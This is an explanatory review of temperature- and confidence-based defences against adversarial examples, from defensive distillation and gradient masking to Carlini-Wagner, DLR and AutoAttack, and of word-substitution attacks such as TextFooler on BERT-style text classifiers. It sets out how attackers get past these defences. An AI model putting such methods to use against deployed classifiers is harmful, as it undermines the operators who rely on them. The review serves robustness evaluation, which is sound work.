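# Confidence-based defences against adversarial attacks, and the attacks that survive them

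## What a classifier returns and how attackers use it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, or emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they usually return both a class and the estimated probability that it is right. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same thing in it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists work on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases of such attacks, and dates the first effective method against neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

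Many attacks find adversarial inputs by trial and error. The attacker changes the input a little, sends it to the classifier, checks whether the confidence in the right answer has dropped, and repeats. An obvious defence is to alter the reported confidence without changing the classifier's decisions, so that the attacker can't rely on it to guide the search. How well this works depends on how much information the altered output still contains.

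Attackers work within a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the distance between the original input and the altered one. Without a cap the problem is trivial, since anyone can get a classifier to answer "dog" by swapping in a picture of a dog. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defines x as an adversarial example for a clean input x₀ if x lies within distance ε of x₀ and the classifier gives the two different labels. For images, a common measure of distance is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 12.75 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by up to ε. The L2 norm instead measures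 the overall length of the change, and L0 the number of values changed, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the norm and the budget.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it return one particular wrong class, which is harder. Researchers normally attack only inputs that the classifier already gets right. They report either the attack success rate or accuracy under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its limits. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs still classified correctly after the attack. If a classifier is right on 95% of inputs and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, accuracy under attack is 57%.

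### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one raw number for each class, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no natural unit. To turn them into probabilities the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The highest of these, 0.705, is the classifier's confidence.

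Softmax keeps the classes in order, because a larger logit has a larger exponential. It discards everything else about the logits except the gaps between them. Adding 100 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which would cancel in the division. The probability of cat divided by the probability of dog equals exp(4 − 3), about 2.72. Anyone who has the probabilities can therefore take logarithms of their ratios to recover the gaps between the logits, but not the logits themselves.

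The most important gap is the margin, which is the score of the current class minus the highest score among the other classes. In the example, the margin is 1 in logits and 0.446 in probabilities. That choice affects its size but not its sign, and the label changes when the margin falls below zero.

### Descending the margin

Suppose the attacker slightly changes a few pixels of the cat photograph, and the logits become 3.8, 3.1 and 1. The label is still cat, so an attacker who can see only the label learns very little from this query. An attacker who can see the scores learns that the change is worth keeping, because the confidence has fallen from 0.705 to 0.642 and the logit margin from 1 to 0.7.

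Score-based attacks, which query the classifier and use the numerical scores it returns, repeat this step until the margin turns negative or the queries run out. There are two broad kinds, and the difference between them matters for every defence that distorts scores. A gradient-estimation attack estimates how fast the margin changes in each direction. The attacker picks a random direction u, queries the classifier at x and at a point a short step μ along u, divides the difference in margin by μ, and multiplies u by the result. Averaged over many random directions, this approximates the gradient, the list of rates at which the margin would change if each pixel changed. The attacker then takes a step in the direction that the estimate indicates will lower the margin. In a random-search attack, the attacker proposes a change and keeps it if the new margin is lower than the best so far, without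 estimating the gradient.

Gradient estimation uses the size of the difference between two of the classifier's outputs, while random search needs only the sign. Shrinking every difference without changing its sign therefore makes gradient estimation harder, because the differences are harder to distinguish from rounding error, but in principle it doesn't hinder random search.

Either kind of attack quickly defeats an undefended classifier. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best score-based attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, need fewer than 100 queries to halve a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. An attacker who sends so few queries can pass for an ordinary customer.

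### Calibration, the original use of temperature

An operator could withhold the scores from attackers, but honest users would lose them too, and they need them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that a self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure whether the road is clear, and that an automated diagnosis system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

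For this the confidence has to be honest. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

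ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. In an example with 100 predictions, 60 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95, and 51 of those (85%) are right. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

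Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were much more accurate than their predecessors but much worse calibrated, almost always because they were overconfident. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities of those correct answers towards one. On CIFAR-100, a version of the image collection with a hundred classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for a small network of an older design.

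The remedy was almost embarrassingly simple. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Guo and colleagues chose the T that gave the correct answers the highest likelihood on labelled examples the network had not trained on. Searching for this single number takes a fraction of a second. The ECE of the 110-layer network fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the ECE of a 152-layer network fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible corrections with many parameters did no better and sometimes far worse; one raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%.

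The formula predates Guo and colleagues. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a test that David Cox published in 1958 for checking whether two-class probabilities vary too much or too little. They also credit Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues with popularising temperature alongside softmax in 2015. Guo and colleagues introduced its use to calibrate modern neural networks. They wanted a network's confidence to match its accuracy and were not trying to improve security.

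### What temperature can and cannot change

The cat photograph shows the effect. Its logits stay at 4, 3 and 1 throughout, and only the temperature varies.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin in logits after division by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.328 | 0.01 |

Serving outputs at T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together (flattening), while T below 1 moves the top probability towards one (sharpening). As T grows without limit, all K classes approach 1/K, here one third. As T shrinks towards zero, the top class approaches one and the others approach zero. Between these extremes, confidence falls steadily as T rises. Mattei and Loureiro show that uncertainty also rises with temperature, whether measured by entropy or by most other reasonable measures.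 The probability of a class below the top one can rise and then fall as T increases, as dog does here, going from 0.259 up to 0.342 and then down to 0.334.

So temperature changes the size of the gaps. Three things within a single answer are beyond its reach, and each follows from the formula. Dividing by a positive number cannot make a smaller logit larger than a bigger one, so the top class stays on top. For the same reason the whole order of the classes stays as it was. And the ratio between any two logit gaps is fixed, because both gaps shrink by the same factor. Cat leads dog by 1 and dog leads fox by 2; at T = 100 the leads are 0.01 and 0.02, still one to two. (All this holds for one input at a time. Between two inputs, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out, temperature can change which of them gets the higher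 confidence.)

Temperature scaling preserves the ratios between logit gaps, so an attacker who knows T can undo the flattening. Mattei and Loureiro express the scaling without logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. To reverse it, the attacker raises the flattened probabilities to the power T and rescales again. An attacker who does not know T can still recover every logit gap up to one common factor.

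Rounding makes this reversal less accurate. Taking logarithms of the three-decimal figures in the bottom row of the table and multiplying by 100 gives gaps of about 1.2 and 1.8, where the true gaps are 1 and 2. With six decimals the error would nearly disappear. A fixed temperature determines how many digits the attacker needs, so much of its protection against this reversal depends on how many digits the service prints.

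Mattei and Loureiro consider every linear rule that multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant list. They prove that only temperature scaling never changes the top class on any input, apart from adding the same number to all the logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. A defender who wants to distort the scores further and still keep every label has to use a nonlinear rule or change the temperature from one query to the next.

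Calibration and defence also require different temperatures. Guo and colleagues chose T to match confidence to accuracy. A defender who chooses T to withhold information from an attacker will usually go well past that value, leaving honest users with poorly calibrated confidence scores. For example, a three-class classifier that is right nine times in ten but reports a confidence of 0.34 on every input has an ECE of 56%.

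### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of this information the service reveals. The example below shows what attackers with decreasing access would see for the same cat photograph, first without a defence and then with the outputs served at T = 100.

| Access | At T = 1 | At T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | logits 4, 3, 1 and exact gradients | the same |
| Full scores | cat 0.705, dog 0.259, fox 0.035 | cat 0.338, dog 0.334, fox 0.328 |
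| Top-k scores (k = 1) | cat 0.705 | cat 0.338 |
| Ranked labels | cat, dog, fox | cat, dog, fox |
| Top label | cat | cat |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, so they can run a private copy of the network and compute gradients directly. They can easily remove a temperature that the operator applies only when serving predictions, but a temperature used in training can make the gradients vanish. NIST's broader definition also gives the attacker the training data and knowledge of any defence. These assumptions are meant to test a system against the worst case.

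Attackers who cannot see inside the model have to send it queries. Research usually assumes that they get back a score for every class, but commercial services typically return scores for only a few of the likeliest classes, according to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks. The survey found only one published attack designed expressly for that situation, which came from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). Ilyas and colleagues used it against Google's Cloud Vision service, which at the time returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and those scores did not add up to one. In their tests on ImageNet photographs, a targeted attack with a perturbation budget of 0.05 needed a median of 11,550 queries when it had all 1,000 probabilities, and 49,624, about four times as many, when it had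 only the top class and its score. The success rate fell only from 99.2% to 93.6%.

An attacker with less access sees only an ordered list of the top classes, without scores, as in the photo-tagging applications that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. This is a ranked-label attack. An attacker with the least access sees only the predicted class. This is a top-label attack, which the literature also calls decision-based or hard-label. Authors use the term "label-only" differently. Ilyas and colleagues include ranked lists in it, whereas others use it for the top label alone.

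The levels are ordered by how much information they return, though this order is strict only when k stays the same. (A ranked list of ten labels and a single score for the top class each contain something that the other lacks.) The order does not reliably predict attack strength. Suya and colleagues built an improved attack for services that return the top class with its score, gave it up to 100,000 queries, and found that it mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignored the score. An attacker can always discard information, so extra scores cannot make the best possible attack weaker. The result must therefore reflect how much effort researchers have put into each setting. It still matters for evaluating a defence, because an attacker may have other options when a score-based attack fails. Some attackers hardly need the target's answers, because they craft adversarial examples on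 their own substitute model and count on some of them also fooling the target.

A defender may choose to alter the scores because retraining the classifier on adversarial examples multiplies the computation needed for training, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs (by more than 10% on ImageNet, according to Chen and colleagues) and requires access to the model and data that an operator may not have. A step that alters the scores after the last layer can be added to a finished model, takes little extra computation and can leave every prediction unchanged. However, an attacker can still read whatever the defender doesn't alter.

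A defence that changes the reported scores but never the predicted class is label-preserving. Temperature is the simplest case. It leaves both the ranked labels and the top label unchanged, as the bottom two rows of the table show. Some label-preserving defences also scramble the order of the lower classes, but none can change the top label. Fu and colleagues say their own method "neither helps nor harms" against a top-label attack.

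## Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the first well-known defence built on temperature, was designed to resist white-box attacks. It changes how the network is trained but leaves the served outputs at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues had already used distillation to compress models, training a small network on the probabilities that a large one produced. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the procedure for security and kept both networks the same size. Their procedure has four steps.

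1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labelled examples at a high temperature T (up to 100 in their tests).
2. Run the teacher on the same examples, still at T, and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network, the student, on the soft labels at the same T.
4. Deploy the student at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected a student trained on the teacher's soft labels to fit its examples less tightly, and so to react less abruptly when someone altered an input slightly. If a 7 is so badly written that it resembles a 1, the teacher may give it a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. An ordinary label assigns all the probability to 7, which pushes the network towards more certainty than the image justifies.

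Dividing the logits by a high temperature T during training flattens the probabilities, so the student can match its soft labels only by producing larger logits. Suppose the soft label for the cat photograph is 0.705 cat, 0.259 dog and 0.035 fox. Logits of 4, 3 and 1 would produce it at T = 1, but at T = 100 the student needs 400, 300 and 100. At deployment the logits are no longer divided by T but are still large, so the student's confidence in cat differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Carlini and Wagner later found that, on handwritten digits, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

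### Why the gradient vanishes

Papernot and colleagues derived how fast the probability of class i changes with a pixel x:

∂pᵢ/∂x = (pᵢ / T) × Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zₗ/∂x)

For fixed logits, a higher softmax temperature T makes the network's output less sensitive to its input. Papernot et al. hypothesised that training would build this lower sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when T was set back to 1, but they said the idea needed further formal analysis.

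However, the logits can also change. If they grow a hundredfold, so do their derivatives, which cancels the division by T during training. When T returns to 1, the larger derivatives remain and would by themselves make the gradient steeper. The gradient vanishes because the product of the two probabilities becomes tiny. For cat and dog, this product is 0.705 × 0.259, or about 0.18, in the ordinary network and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in the distilled one. Even multiplied by 100, it is still below 10⁻³⁸, which is roughly where the 32-bit numbers usually used in neural networks start to lose precision. Many programs round numbers that small to zero.

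Attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss fail in the same way. This is the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the distilled network, the probabilities match the labels 1, 0 and 0 to within rounding, so the attacker gets a gradient of zeros. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary between cat and dog, so the nearest adversarial example is exactly as close as before. Making the gradient useless to the attacker without moving the adversarial examples is called gradient masking, and here it is caused by softmax saturation.

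Papernot and colleagues found that distillation at T = 100 increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. They interpreted these near-zero gradients as a sign that the model had become smoother.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs to pick a few pixels, then changes those by a large amount. The test used 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each image, the attack tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values per attempt.

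| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it.

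### Dividing by T again

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) adapted JSMA to distilled networks by dividing the student's logits by the training temperature before applying softmax, which restored the gradients. It also simplified the rule for choosing pixels, so that the attack picked one at a time instead of searching over pairs. On MNIST, against a student distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner call this comparison not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, but the results make it unlikely that distillation had made the network harder to fool.

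Their second attack avoids softmax altogether. It comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and attackers and evaluators still use it. Given an image x and a target class t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, f measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit of any other class, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The parameter κ sets how far the target's logit should exceed the others; at κ = 0, a tie is enough. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds it by repeated trials for each image. This search matters against defensive distillation because if the logits are a hundred times larger, f is too, and a smaller c compensates.

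Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. For all seven, reaching zero meant reaching the target class, but cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended, performed worst, producing changes about three times as large as the best candidate did. They then built versions of the attack for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. All three succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen target class, with distillation at T = 100.

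| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That seems right for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%, which is more than their summary suggests but still poor protection. An L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by less than 3 steps out of 255. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as in the original work, but the distance their own L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

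Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They crafted adversarial examples on an ordinary network, setting the attack's confidence parameter κ high so that the network misclassified them by a wide margin, and tested them on the distilled network. At κ = 40, practically all of them fooled it. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed only κ = 20, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

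The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. It failed on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they said they could not explain why.

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that an attack's success depended less on its sophistication than on whether it had a target. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct class, where pᵢ − yᵢ is zero. A targeted attack lowers the loss of the class it wants. If the target is dog, then y is 1 for dog, p is 0, and the derivative is −1, which is about as large as its magnitude can get. In their tests, a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which is older and much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's attack, got past distillation.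 (JSMA is targeted too, but half of its rule for picking pixels relies on the derivative for the correct class, which has vanished.) Carlini and Wagner's fast gradient sign attack was also targeted, yet it met zero gradients. The software may explain the difference, since a program obtains the −1 if it computes the loss directly from the logits, but not if it first rounds the target's probability to zero and then takes the logarithm.

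Katzir and Elovici claim that distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks, but this holds only for attacks that use the cross-entropy gradient at T = 1. An attacker who first divides the logits also recovers the untargeted gradient. Their more useful finding is that the teacher was unnecessary. They trained a single network at high temperature on ordinary labels, set T to 1, and got the same accuracy and resistance as distillation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that the knowledge in the soft labels was not protecting the student.

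### What the authors replied and revised

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) defended the method with a new experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report dated 19 July. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3 per pixel succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at T = 100. The numbers are no doubt right, but saturation stops unmodified gradient attacks like this one, and the experiment did not test the objection that a modified attack would succeed.

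By the following year they had conceded the point. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accept that attackers can evade the original defence, both by transferring examples from an undefended network and by optimising as Carlini and Wagner did, and they name gradient masking as the reason the second route works. Their revision keeps T = 1 throughout. It runs the first network about 20 times on each training example, each time with a different random selection of its neurons switched off, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra class for outliers. Its training label for each example puts most of the probability on the correct class and moves some to the outlier class, in proportion to that variation:

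outlier share = α × σ(x) / max σ

Here σ(x) is the variation for the example x, and max σ is the largest variation in the training set. The parameter α, which they set to 0.9, controls how much probability can move. An altered input counts as handled if the network still recognises the digit or rejects the input as an outlier.

Accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of them. It handled a large share of the digits altered by JSMA and the fast gradient method when the L2 change was below 4. An optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner still evaded it under a range of settings. Examples transferred from other networks did about as well as direct attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel take as a sign that the gradients were no longer masked. They tested only on MNIST and describe the evaluation as preliminary. The revised method drops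 the temperature and adds a new class, so it keeps little of the original idea apart from training one network on another's outputs.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Dividing the logits by T works if the attacker knows that the defender used a temperature and knows its value. But any training method that produces large logits will saturate softmax in the same way, and an evaluator may have no reason to suspect it. Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a CIFAR-10 network that another group had trained to resist attacks. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, which takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss and pulls the image back within the budget after each step. The gradient was zero for almost every input value, and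 the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing the network's decisions.

Their general remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With y as the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ as the logits sorted from the largest down, it is

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the logit margin of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph this gives −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = −1/3, and for the distilled version −(400 − 300)/(400 − 100), which is also −1/3. Any common factor in the logits cancels, so neither the loss's value nor its gradient depends on their scale. The value would stay the same even if the factor changed at random with every query. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive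 only when the classifier is wrong, so increasing it moves the input towards a change of label.

Carlini and Wagner's logit margin has no denominator, so it grows with the logits. This seldom matters, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Across the networks they tested, the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 better.

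They also made a targeted version, which replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class t and adjusts the denominator so that the ratio can't become constant:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

This version of PGD is one of four attacks in the AutoAttack test suite. The others are PGD on cross-entropy, FAB, which searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores. Both PGD attacks adjust their step size automatically, because a badly chosen step can also make a weak defence look strong. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

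On the CIFAR-10 network with the vanishing gradients, accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack. Targeted DLR reduced it to 41.16%. Another network's accuracy fell from 89.48% under cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that use no randomness, and for all but one, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test but do not claim that surviving it proves a defence is sound.

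### Gradient masking in current evaluations

DLR needs a third class for its denominator, so it did not work unmodified when Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. These networks have only two classes, marked and blank. The task is easy and nobody had tried to defend the networks, yet the usual white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional ones (the standard type for images). Some images kept their correct label even when the attacker could change them without limit. Such an attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one, so the attacks' failure was not evidence of robustness. Mahmood and colleagues traced it to gradients that the computer had rounded to zero, and adapted DLR to two classes to get around the problem. As far as they know, every earlier example of gradient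 masking came from a defence.

Another fix keeps the cross-entropy loss but rescales the logits. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide all the logits by the gap between the top two, treated as a constant, and then multiply them by a number t. With t = 1, the distilled network's logits of 400, 300 and 100 become 4, 3 and 1. The attacker can do this without knowing T. An earlier version set t to 1 based on experiments. Yu and colleagues instead derive the best value from the size of the useful part of the gradient, which is proportional to t × (1 − p₍₁₎), where p₍₁₎ is the top probability after rescaling. This product is small when t is small, but it also vanishes when t is large because p₍₁₎ approaches 1. With two classes, it peaks at t ≈ 1.28. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting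 attack was stronger than those using plain cross-entropy, the Carlini and Wagner loss or DLR.

AutoAttack remains the usual starting point. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for the field. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that calls for attacks adapted to the defence, several kinds of attack, and evidence that each ran long enough to converge. AutoAttack covers the last two but cannot tailor an attack to a particular defence. Results still depend heavily on how the evaluator configures the attack, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns.

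Researchers who propose defences now often test separately for gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) measures accuracy at increasing attack strengths, checks that the advantage over the undefended baseline stays steady, and then runs AutoAttack because it includes both white-box and black-box attacks. Such checks are particularly important for temperature, since papers continue to report that raising it improves robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at high temperature gives "enormous robustness" against gradient-based untargeted attacks. A saturated softmax would produce the same result against attacks that use ordinary cross-entropy, so this finding alone can't show whether the model is robust or only masking its gradients.

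*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of the search with a quick screening step before the full evaluation, and reports that this step detects gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flags. One of its three signals is the difference between white-box and black-box results. An attacker with the parameters can do everything an attacker with only query access can, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack probably lacks a useful gradient. This signal would have flagged Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 79.67% under the white-box attack on cross-entropy but 47.99% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

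## Text classifiers served at extreme temperatures

Defensive distillation used a high temperature in training and served the network at T = 1. An operator can instead train the network normally and divide its logits by an extreme temperature when it answers queries. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked the same network served at a very high temperature, which flattens its output probabilities, and at a very low one, which sharpens them. They then let the attacker choose a temperature too.

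Their main test used DeBERTa, a pre-trained language model that they trained further to label one-sentence film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes website as positive or negative. Across three training runs, it classified an average of 88.96% of the test reviews correctly.

### How text attacks use confidence

Attackers can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so they replace or misspell a few words and try to keep the meaning intact. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that uses the classifier's confidence twice.

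1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls. The words whose deletion causes the largest drops go to the top of a list.
2. It works down the list, trying up to 50 near-synonyms for each word and discarding any that are the wrong part of speech or change the meaning too much. If a synonym changes the label, the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attack keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

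TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per review.

Raina and colleagues used TextFooler and three other attacks that also replace influential words. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), PWWS takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and BAE gets its replacements from a BERT model that fills in blanks. DeepWordBug makes small spelling mistakes, such as "Artsit" for "Artist", so that the classifier no longer recognises the word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) designed it for attackers who see only the classifier's outputs, in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, although Raina and colleagues describe it as a white-box attack. All four are therefore score-based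 attacks, which a temperature at deployment should disrupt.

### Flattening and sharpening compared

The unaltered network's average confidence on the test reviews was 97.08%, compared with 99.98% for the sharpened version and 50.00007% for the flattened one. With two classes, 50.00007% corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.000003 after dividing by the temperature T, so if the original gaps were a few units wide, T was a million or more. The table gives accuracy under attack.

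| Attack | Unaltered | Flattened | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 21.0% | 54.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 25.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |

TextFooler succeeded on 80% of the reviews that the unaltered network classified correctly. Its success rate was 76% when the network's output probabilities were flattened and 39% when they were sharpened. Raina and colleagues also tried four methods of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, and none raised accuracy under TextFooler above 22.4%. Sharpening changed only the temperature and left the label of every possible review unchanged, so it could not have removed any adversarial examples, even though it appeared to do far better than adversarial training.

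RoBERTa and BERT, two other language models, showed much the same pattern on these reviews. So flattening did much less than sharpening, even though it looks like the obvious way to hide information.

### Why sharpening disrupted the search more

With two classes, confidence at any given temperature depends only on the logit gap and rises with it. TextFooler ranks words by the confidence left after deleting each one. With unlimited numerical precision, the ranking would therefore be the same at every temperature.

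In practice, sharpening the network greatly changed the order in which the attacks ranked words. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings on the unaltered and sharpened networks, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. The researchers conclude that extreme confidence makes the attacker's signal noisy.

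For TextFooler, this noise probably comes from rounding. 32-bit arithmetic rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1, and a two-class network passes that point when the logit gap, after division by T, exceeds about 17. At T = 0.1, every review with an original gap above 1.7 gets a confidence of exactly 1. Most reviews would still get 1 after losing a word, so many words tie when the attack ranks them by importance. Synonyms tie in the same way, so the scores give the attacker no useful information until the label is about to change.

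Rounding affects a flattened network differently. Near 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, which leaves only roughly a dozen evenly spaced values between 0.5 and the flattened network's average confidence of 0.5000007. A deletion that removes a fifth of the logit gap still lowers the score by a step or two, so the attack can find the most influential words and misses only the weaker ones. Raina and colleagues measured the rank correlation only for the sharpened network, so this explanation of the difference is inferred from arithmetic rather than tested directly.

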